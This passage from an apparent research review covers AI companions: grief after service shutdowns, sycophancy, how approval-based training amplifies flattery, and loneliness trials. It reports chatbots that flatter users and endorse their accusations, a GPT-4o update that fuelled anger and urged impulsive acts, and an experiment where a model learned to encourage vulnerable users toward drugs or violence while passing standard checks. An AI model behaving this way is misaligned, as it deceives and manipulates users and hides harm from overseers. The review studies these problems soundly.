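Do and colleagues collected 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven removed a companion, model or whole service. Seven cut how much users could talk or how much history they could keep, and five restricted what they could talk about. Four changed the underlying model, two removed a way of reaching the companion, such as an iPhone app, and one, Replika's, removed a single feature. Half of the 30 came from safety concerns or legal and regulatory pressure, so measures to protect users can also take away something they value.

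For 19 of the events, the researchers examined about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for shifts in mood unrelated to companions. For an average event, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10%, of stress by 6% and of suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, though the plausible range for the last figure includes no change. These increases are from low starting points. If 2% of posts had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before a change, about 2.2% would show them afterwards.

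The effect of a change depended more on what it interrupted than on its technical size. When a change removed or restricted something users relied on to sustain the relationship, the immediate rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% greater than after other changes, and the rise for loneliness was 35% greater. Stress, anxiety and depression then fell back faster after such changes, which suggests an acute reaction that eases within days or weeks.

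Several features of the study may exaggerate the harm. The researchers counted a change as a disruption only if it cut off users' access entirely or provoked a documented negative reaction, so updates that nobody minded are missing. The software detected suicidal expression from words and short phrases, and it may have misread some posts saying that a company had "killed" a companion. With only 19 events, estimates of what makes a disruption worse are rough. Language about grief was more positive, not less, after the changes that interrupted relationships most, perhaps because people were sharing fond memories.

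The most useful finding for companies is that the immediate rise in the odds of loneliness was 49% greater when they offered users no practical help. Practical help here means options users can act on, such as exporting their conversations, keeping the old model for a while or moving the companion elsewhere. Inflection, for example, gave users of its Pi assistant a way to export their chats when the company shifted its focus to business customers. Companies offered such help in only eight of the 30 disruptions.

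Advance warning made no clear difference to the immediate reaction in these data, but an experiment cited by Do and colleagues found that it softened the sense of loss, especially for strongly attached users. Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, gave about a week's notice and no help with the transition. Many of its users tried to rebuild their companions on other platforms, and some described the closure as a death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes that companies plan the ending in advance by having the companion help its user practise skills for human relationships, which the user would keep after the service closes. Nobody has yet tested whether this preparation reduces grief.

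## Flattery and agreement presented as emotional support

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the steering that made the AI warmer also made it more sycophantic. Someone in distress may find it hard to tell warmth from agreement, because both feel like support. Suppose a user writes, "my sister ruined my birthday on purpose." A kind reply could accept her feeling, agree with her account or praise her:

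- "That sounds really painful, especially on a day you'd been looking forward to."
- "She knew exactly what she was doing, and it was cruel."
- "You're such a generous person, and you handled it better than most people would."

The AI can safely accept the feeling whether or not the sister meant any harm, because the user is hurt either way. Calling the sister cruel is endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame. That account could be correct, but the AI has only the user's word for it. The praise is for conduct the user hasn't described. Endorsement and praise become sycophancy when they go beyond what the facts support, so calling the sister cruel would be reasonable if the user had pasted in a text in which her sister admitted being cruel.

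An AI can flatter a user while contradicting what she wrote. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you".

An excitable tone is an unreliable sign of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, treats uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement as separate qualities. Participants gave highly sycophantic chatbots much higher ratings than less sycophantic ones for agreement and obsequiousness, but only moderately higher ratings for excitement.

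Companion apps were affirming users well before the current models came out. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations that users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots tended to mirror users' emotions and consistently affirmed them. People choose which conversations to post, and the models of that period were much weaker, so ordinary chats today may look different.

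### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comforts people and how often it takes their side. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had the model answer each post three times: once without special instructions, once with a prompt saying it was a close friend of the writer, and once with a prompt saying it was the writer's therapist.

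Two other AI models then scored the replies, about 9,000 of them, for nine behaviours. The researchers used statistical analysis to sort the behaviours into three groups that tended to vary together, which they call Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations each persona moved the score from the default.

| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies containing each behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
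|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Accepting the feeling, calming it, affirming the writer's worth | 80% to 93% | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction, gently questioning a moral judgement | 68% to 85% | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Agreeing about causes, agreeing with a moral judgement, intensifying the emotion | 19% to 40% | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist personas both comforted the writer more than the default did. The friend also endorsed the writer's views more and reframed them less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. These shifts are modest. The friend agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and with the writer's moral judgement 7 points more often. It was no more likely to intensify the emotion, so the extra agreement came in a fairly calm tone.

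Endorsement, meaning whether a reply took the writer's side, was almost unrelated to how soothing the reply was. Praise is harder to separate from comfort because the Soothe group includes affirming the writer's worth, so a high Soothe score could partly reflect flattery.

People who vented received more endorsement than people who asked for advice, even when the researchers controlled for topic and negative emotion. The friend and therapist personas also differed more in how they answered venting than in how they answered requests for advice. An angry user who vents to a friendly persona is therefore especially likely to be told she is right.

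People do not always notice when a reply takes sides. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to look for the same nine behaviours in 90 of the replies, and two clinically trained annotators independently checked 60 of these. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, or 60%. They also rated the three versions about equally helpful, giving the friend version 2.87 out of 4, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73.

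The 60% figure comes from only 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. That range includes the same raters' 67% for reframing, so endorsement may be no harder to spot. The experts also had trouble with endorsement. Their agreement was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained people can reasonably differ over whether "I can see why you think she meant it" endorses the accusation.

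The researchers worry that endorsement could increase distress in the same way as co-rumination, in which friends go over a problem together again and again. These conversations are supportive, but they keep attention on what went wrong, confirm the most painful interpretation and can intensify the feeling. The user and a friend might start with the ruined party and end up listing everything the sister has done since childhood. An AI can continue such a conversation long after a friend would have gotten tired or changed the subject.

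Chi and colleagues show that a model sometimes confirms a painful interpretation, which is one part of co-rumination. They studied only the first reply to each post and did not measure how anyone felt afterwards, so it is an inference that such replies would make a user more upset over a long conversation.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

A company can end up with a flattering assistant without wanting one. A common form of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows:

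1. The company trains a model on a huge amount of text and then on examples of good replies.
2. People compare pairs of replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
4. The company adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Training an AI on people's choices between replies can teach it to flatter, if people tend to prefer replies that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this tendency in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The preference was mild, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and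 people also favoured truthful replies.

Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Reward models usually assume that

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where *r* is a reply's score. If people choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing reply scores about 0.41 higher. In an idealised version of the final step, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number β (beta) measures how hard the company pushes the assistant towards high scores.

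With a gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by 1.5. Suppose the assistant agreed 30% of the time before this training. It would agree 39% of the time with β at 1, and 76% with β at 5, even though people preferred agreement in only 60% of comparisons.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, in an idealised setting, agreement with a user's false belief increases exactly when training tends to favour agreeing replies. They then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous reply. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, replies that accepted the user's mistake scored higher on average than corrections.

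When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those questions but less so on the others. Selecting for approval therefore favoured truth over flattery more often than not. But raters can look up the answer to a factual question. They have less reason to resist the more pleasing reply when they have no correct answer to compare it with, such as when judging whether the sister meant to ruin the party.

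Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate replies to their own messages, because they already hold the belief in question. This could help explain why the lay raters in the Reddit study, who were reading strangers' posts, did not find the friend's replies more helpful than the therapist's.

A rating given straight after a reply can't reflect what happens later. Suppose a companion tells a user that her sister was cruel, and the user clicks thumbs-up and sends her sister a furious message. The quarrel might last for months, but the thumbs-up would still count as satisfaction in the training data. The quarrel also hurts the sister, who never rates the reply. The user's own enjoyment of such replies may fade too, as it did with the warm models in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

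In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this problem. They trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users confided in the model, as they might in a therapist, that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. The model learned to encourage them when they rewarded encouragement.

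The model learned this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement. It identified them from hints in their background, such as dependence on the chatbot, and gave everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy. Real users would be harder to identify, because the researchers had included gullibility in the vulnerable users' descriptions. But the experiment shows how a model could harm a few people while its average ratings and ordinary spot checks looked fine.

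### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too flattering and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By 27 April, the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

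The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to its training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, involving memory and more recent data, weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not establish how much each change contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

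Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

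OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better guide than an immediate thumbs-up but still measures approval. For example, a user who has fallen out with her sister may be very satisfied with an assistant that took her side.

Flattery does not seem to have grown steadily worse since then. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy. The messages were about economic decisions, so the result may not apply to conversations about family quarrels.

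### What flattering replies do to people

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Newer models may side with users less often.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. Compared with the disapproving AI, the affirming one had these effects:

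| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher (about 1 point on a 7-point scale) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 10% lower (about half a point) |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. An affirming reply made them more convinced that they were right, even when its tone was neutral and machine-like. Telling them that it came from an AI did not weaken the effect. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

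These experiments compare flattery with disapproval, so the disapproving AI may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Such doubt is useful when they are in the wrong but harmful otherwise. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, and found milder effects. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral one, and were just as able to consider the other person's perspective.

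The same researchers ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Participants with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral AI. Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from challenge making people reconsider rather than from flattery making them stubborn. The comparison isn't exact, because blaming someone less does not necessarily make people more willing to apologise.

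In the trial, people who had the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it and more inclined to act on its advice than people who had the neutral one. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions in real life, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, but the trial lasted only three weeks.

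Conlon and Schwardmann found that even biased advice can make people less one-sided. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, which raised 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. But after these discussions, people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not talked to an AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the AI to push participants further apart.

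The AI seems to have helped because it told people things they had not considered, and they may have allowed for its tendency to agree. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, the two sides moved closer together by a smaller amount, but they still ended up no further apart than people without an AI. This is encouraging for many everyday decisions but less so for the quarrel between the sisters, because an AI may have plenty of information about investing, but its only information about the birthday comes from the user.

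The evidence on whether people want flattery is mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue with. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic.

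These findings are compatible if people like some affirmation but dislike too much of it, in the same way that participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial preferred moderate warmth. In that case, competition between companies would discourage extreme flattery but give them little reason to remove ordinary flattery.

### The case for validation

Some people say affirmation from an AI helps them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 10% were positive. Some users valued ChatGPT as easily accessible therapeutic support. Others worried that constant validation would encourage people to cut off friends and relatives, and some lost motivation when they realised their confidence had rested on flattery.

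Correction can also make people feel disrespected. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with several versions of an AI and rated an objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. They also trusted the objective version about half a point less than the unmodified AI. They still had slightly more exchanges with the objective version (3.57 on average) than with the most sycophantic one (3.28). However, they were taking part in a study, and a distressed user at home who feels disrespected might close the app.

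A supportive reply should agree with the user when she is right. If a woman describes a partner who takes her wages and reads her messages, an assistant that suggests innocent explanations could make her doubt an accurate judgement. Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can be appropriate when someone has treated the user unfairly. They are concerned about replies that treat an uncertain interpretation as settled.

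Most of the reasons for validating people are reasons to accept their feelings, which does not require endorsing their accusations. The therapist persona soothed people more than the default did, even though it endorsed them less. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that people accept criticism more easily after some agreement, an argument that could be used to defend flattery. However, their participants were making economic decisions and had little reason to be upset.

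The long-term benefits of flattery are also unproven. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt better right after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to the other versions, but its effect on their emotional wellbeing over the three weeks was no different.

An assistant could reply to the user whose birthday went wrong, "I'm sorry, that sounds like a miserable birthday. If she meant to spoil it, that was cruel. What happened?" This reply accepts her hurt and takes the accusation seriously without declaring the sister guilty. Chi and colleagues suggest checking an assistant's replies for strong endorsement and adding another perspective where appropriate, but they have not yet tested whether users would still feel supported.

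## Comfort for loneliness and its effect on human contact

An assistant that comforts people without flattering them can still affect how often they turn to each other. Loneliness is the feeling of having less social connection than one wants, so a person can feel lonely at a party or feel fine after a week alone. Talking to an AI might ease loneliness, but it might also replace human conversations that would have eased it for longer.

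### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways and asked them to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
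| Talking to a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the stranger each reduced loneliness by about 7 points. The paper concludes that the chatbot worked as well as a person and better than YouTube, but the groups were small, partly because about half of the 601 recruits failed a confusing comprehension check. The results held when the researchers included those people. Based on the published figures, the chatbot could have been about six points better or worse than the stranger. Its advantage over YouTube could be chance, and participants' ratings of how lonely or connected the activity had left them were almost the same for the two, at 34 and 37. The evidence is clearer that the chatbot was better than sitting alone for 15 minutes with no phone.

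The chatbot helped more than participants had expected. To find out why it helped, De Freitas and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,381 people, comparing chatbots that behaved differently. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. An assistant based on the same model, but instructed to be formal and avoid emotional responses, lowered it by 2.1 points, and a bot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no effect. Participants rated how heard they felt, meaning understood and taken seriously, at 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot. Feeling heard explained more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. The assistant in this experiment was much colder than today's ChatGPT or Claude, so the result reflects the effect of warmth and attention, which assistants can also offer.

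Talking to the companion relieved loneliness each day, but the relief did not build up. For a week, 314 people talked to it for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness fell by about 6 points per session. Over the week, their loneliness also fell by 0.9 points a day, compared with 1.4 points a day among 362 people who only answered the daily questions. The researchers suggest that being asked every day how one feels may itself seem caring. In his later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

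### Trials lasting several weeks

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) tested whether daily relief reduces loneliness over time. Li randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another first-year student, or write a single sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, accepted the student's feelings and checked in.

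UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Chatting with the chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. This is consistent with the week-long experiment, in which people also felt better after each chat but had no lasting gain over the control group.

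Sam failed even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026). Li suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. A company might take that as a reason to make its companions seem needy (caregiving capture), but nobody has tested whether looking after a chatbot makes anyone less lonely. Another, more ordinary explanation is that fellow students can meet in person, and a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details when the study ended.

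The human pairs had an unfair advantage because they met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, though memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with. The student trial therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that introducing new students to each other does more for mild loneliness than giving them a chatbot.

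A six-week trial, apparently of Flourish, the wellness app that sent no manipulative farewells, had a better result. According to De Freitas, college students who received the app became less lonely than students who received nothing, and their emotional wellbeing improved. The students with the app may have reported feeling better because they expected to, a problem that Li's trial reduced somewhat by giving its control group a daily task. The results may also differ because the products did. Flourish users came to feel more connected to their university, so the app may have helped by encouraging them to take part in life there, which Sam was not built to do.

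### Whether AI replaces human contact

Surveys regularly find that people who confide in AI are lonelier than people who don't. CRÉDOC, a French research institute, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional purposes always or often feel alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. This difference is weak evidence of how AI affects them, because lonely people have more reason to use it. The same survey found that 17% of people with four or five complaints such as insomnia, nervousness and depression used AI this way, compared with 6% of those with none. The list of complaints also included backache, which chatbots are unlikely to cause, so higher use among people with a problem doesn't show that AI caused it.

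Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same group of more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months, which helps to separate cause from effect. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected later.

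The finding that chatbots increase loneliness therefore depends on which questionnaire is used, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Folk told 404 Media that chatbots could be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human contact. He also warned against calling the pattern a spiral, since something else in people's lives, such as a divorce, could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

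For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a dedicated companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later. Those who were heavily engaged at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. After accounting for in-person time, the researchers could no longer detect a direct link between app use and wellbeing, which is consistent with companions harming users by displacing time with other people.

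But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, alongside that year's app use, so they can't tell whether the app kept people at home or people who were at home anyway opened the app. The estimated link between early use and lower wellbeing through less human contact was also very weak, at about 0.02 standard deviations. And nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out, so those who remained may not be typical.

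Only an experiment can rule out such alternatives, and OpenAI and MIT ran one of the largest. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned people to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. In one version of the results, personal topics slightly increased loneliness. In another, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

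A later analysis by Shi and colleagues did find a change in whom people said they would rather talk to about personal issues. Participants preferred humans at the start. The table shows how their preferences had changed after 28 days of conversations lasting about five minutes each.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything | −5.4% | +9.5% |
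| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues describe path dependence, in which each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. A user confides in the AI and finds it better than she expected, as participants did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The next time she is upset, she thinks of the AI sooner. A friend who is sometimes busy or distracted then has to compete with an AI that is always available.

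The researchers assigned topics at random, so the contrast with the impersonal group is good evidence that the personal conversations caused the shift. It is less clear whether the shift matters, because participants stated a preference and the analysis does not show that they confided in their friends any less. Some may have learned, correctly, that ChatGPT is a decent listener. The trial also had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which found that a warmer AI had no effect on health, has the same limitation.

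*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group. For 21 days, 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games. The study found that the chatbot had no overall effect on their social health or relationships. This suggests that three weeks of use neither cures loneliness nor does serious damage. The study can't exclude a small benefit or harm, because a trial with roughly 90 people in each group will usually miss effects much below 0.4 standard deviations.

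A French trial was large enough to detect much smaller effects. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI they liked, while the other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part, and that those who talked to the AI found the conversations pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

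This is the strongest evidence so far that confiding in AI can reduce human contact, and it comes from ordinary adults using ordinary products. The harm could still be slight. Fréget and colleagues wrote in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the plan they registered before the trial, that they expected to be able to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so an effect could be statistically reliable but too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

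The AI may also be only partly responsible. The treatment required people to spend time on their personal lives every day, and the control group was not asked to do the same with a diary or a friend. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters with an AI ended up slightly worse off than people who debated policy with one. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. If so, an AI that asked about the user's weekend plans might do less harm than one that asked how a quarrel had made her feel.

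In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, helped by a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses. The 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group was less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

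These participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. An assistant can therefore replace human contact without comforting anyone, by answering questions that people used to ask each other. Among those who gave up AI for two weeks, 8% described turning to people for this kind of help, 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

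The effect on loneliness was small, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.19 standard deviations. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users probably did not take part.

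| Study | Random assignment | Comparison without AI | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | No | No | Which change tends to come first |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | That heavy use and less contact go together |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | No | Effects of topic and voice, not of AI use itself |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Yes | Yes, word games | Fairly large effects of a companion |
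| Fréget and colleagues | Yes | Partly, since the control group kept up its usual AI use | Effects of adding daily personal conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, after the first day | Effects of giving up assistants for two weeks |

### Bloom's argument that loneliness is useful

In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) worries about what would happen if companions became better at relieving loneliness. His argument can be set out in four steps.

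1. Loneliness is a signal that a person's ties to others fall short of what she needs.
2. Because the feeling is unpleasant, it moves her to make new ties or repair old ones.
3. A companion can quiet the feeling while leaving her ties as they were.
4. So if she could have acted on the signal, she may lose more than she gains from the relief.

The idea that loneliness is a signal comes from the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who compared it to hunger, thirst and pain. The idea fits the usual definition of loneliness, but it suits some kinds better than others. A student who feels lonely on her third weekend in a new city learns something from the feeling, while a widower who has felt lonely every evening for six years already knows what is missing.

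Bloom thinks people also learn how to behave from loneliness. Someone whose friends stop calling may ask herself whether she talks too much about her hobby, but a companion that always seems fascinated gives her no reason to wonder. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery support this part of the argument, since people who received affirmation were less willing to repair a conflict than those who received criticism.

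There is less evidence that loneliness sends people towards each other. Folk and Dunn found that people who felt poorly connected later used chatbots more, so the feeling does seem to prompt people to act, but it can lead them to whatever is easiest to reach. Bloom fears something similar. He also regards boredom as a signal, and compares curing it with word puzzles to satisfying hunger with sweets. Loneliness can also fail to prompt people to act at all. Bloom describes how mental illness can lead someone to withdraw, which deprives her of honest feedback and makes the illness worse.

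A companion can relieve loneliness for an hour or so without fixing what causes it, but it is doubtful that it can do so over a month. De Freitas and colleagues' participants felt less lonely after each chat, although nothing else in their lives had changed. By the next day they were lonely enough for the chat to help again, so loneliness could still have prompted them to call someone. The students who texted Sam were no less lonely afterward than the journal writers, and the French participants became lonelier than their control group.

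Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Those with closer bonds to an AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly associated with their general loneliness. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show what caused what, but it gives no sign that a close AI companion makes loneliness disappear.

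These results count against Bloom's explanation more than his conclusion. The French participants saw less of other people and felt worse, whereas they should have felt fine about seeing less of them if companions did their damage by muting loneliness. On average, the people who gave up ChatGPT became less lonely while their contact with others rose. On Bloom's account, they should have become lonelier at first and then looked for company. Most of them had used ChatGPT for work, so perhaps they had little comfort to lose.

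The argument fits the evidence better on a shorter timescale. Suppose the new student feels lonely on a Friday evening and is about to knock on a neighbour's door. She talks to an AI companion instead, feels better within an hour, and stays in. By Saturday the relief has worn off, and she has missed the chance to spend the evening with her neighbour. After a month of such evenings, she is lonelier than she would have been without the companion, even though each conversation made her feel better for a while.

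No study has tested this sequence directly, but it would not be hard to do. Researchers could message people several times a day to ask how lonely they were. Whenever someone reported feeling lonely, the researchers would randomly offer them either a chat with a companion or a video of the same length, then record whether they contacted anyone in the next few hours. If the companion reduced loneliness more than the video and also reduced contact, that would support Bloom's mechanism. If both reduced contact equally, the problem would be time spent on screens.

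Even if the mechanism is real, relief harms the student only if she had a better option. Bloom mentions opening ChatGPT after three in the morning when he couldn't sleep and finding the conversation unexpectedly calming, at an hour when he could hardly have called a friend. Relief might also help people act, since a calmer person may find it easier to send a difficult message, and the six-week trial of the wellness app suggests that some products can encourage this.

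The argument is therefore most persuasive for people like the students in Li's trial, who had hundreds of possible friends nearby and benefited more from one of them than from a chatbot. Bloom, too, worries most about the young. He does not predict catastrophe, and he points out that users can ask a companion to flatter them less and disagree more. Few people would think to ask for this when they are lonely, so companies have a reason to consider making the change for them.

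### People who cannot act on the signal

Bloom makes an exception for some people, "especially the elderly or the cognitively impaired", who can't do what loneliness motivates them to do. He thinks that when someone has outlived her friends and can no longer leave the house, her loneliness is needless suffering and comforting her is humane.

He had defended artificial empathy before, in a paper with three colleagues called "In Praise of Empathic A.I." They argued that current AI might in some ways be better company than many real people, and that critics should consider what it could offer the lonely. His essay adds that there is not enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener day after day, so many of them would have nobody to listen to them without an AI.

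As evidence that AI can comfort people, Bloom cites a study of nearly 200 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. Health professionals compared answers from doctors and ChatGPT without knowing which was which, and rated ChatGPT's answers as empathic about ten times as often as the doctors'. He also describes a trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot therapist called Therabot for several weeks. Their symptoms improved more than those of people who had no treatment, and many came to believe that the chatbot cared about them. Bloom acknowledges that nobody yet knows how Therabot compares with a human therapist.

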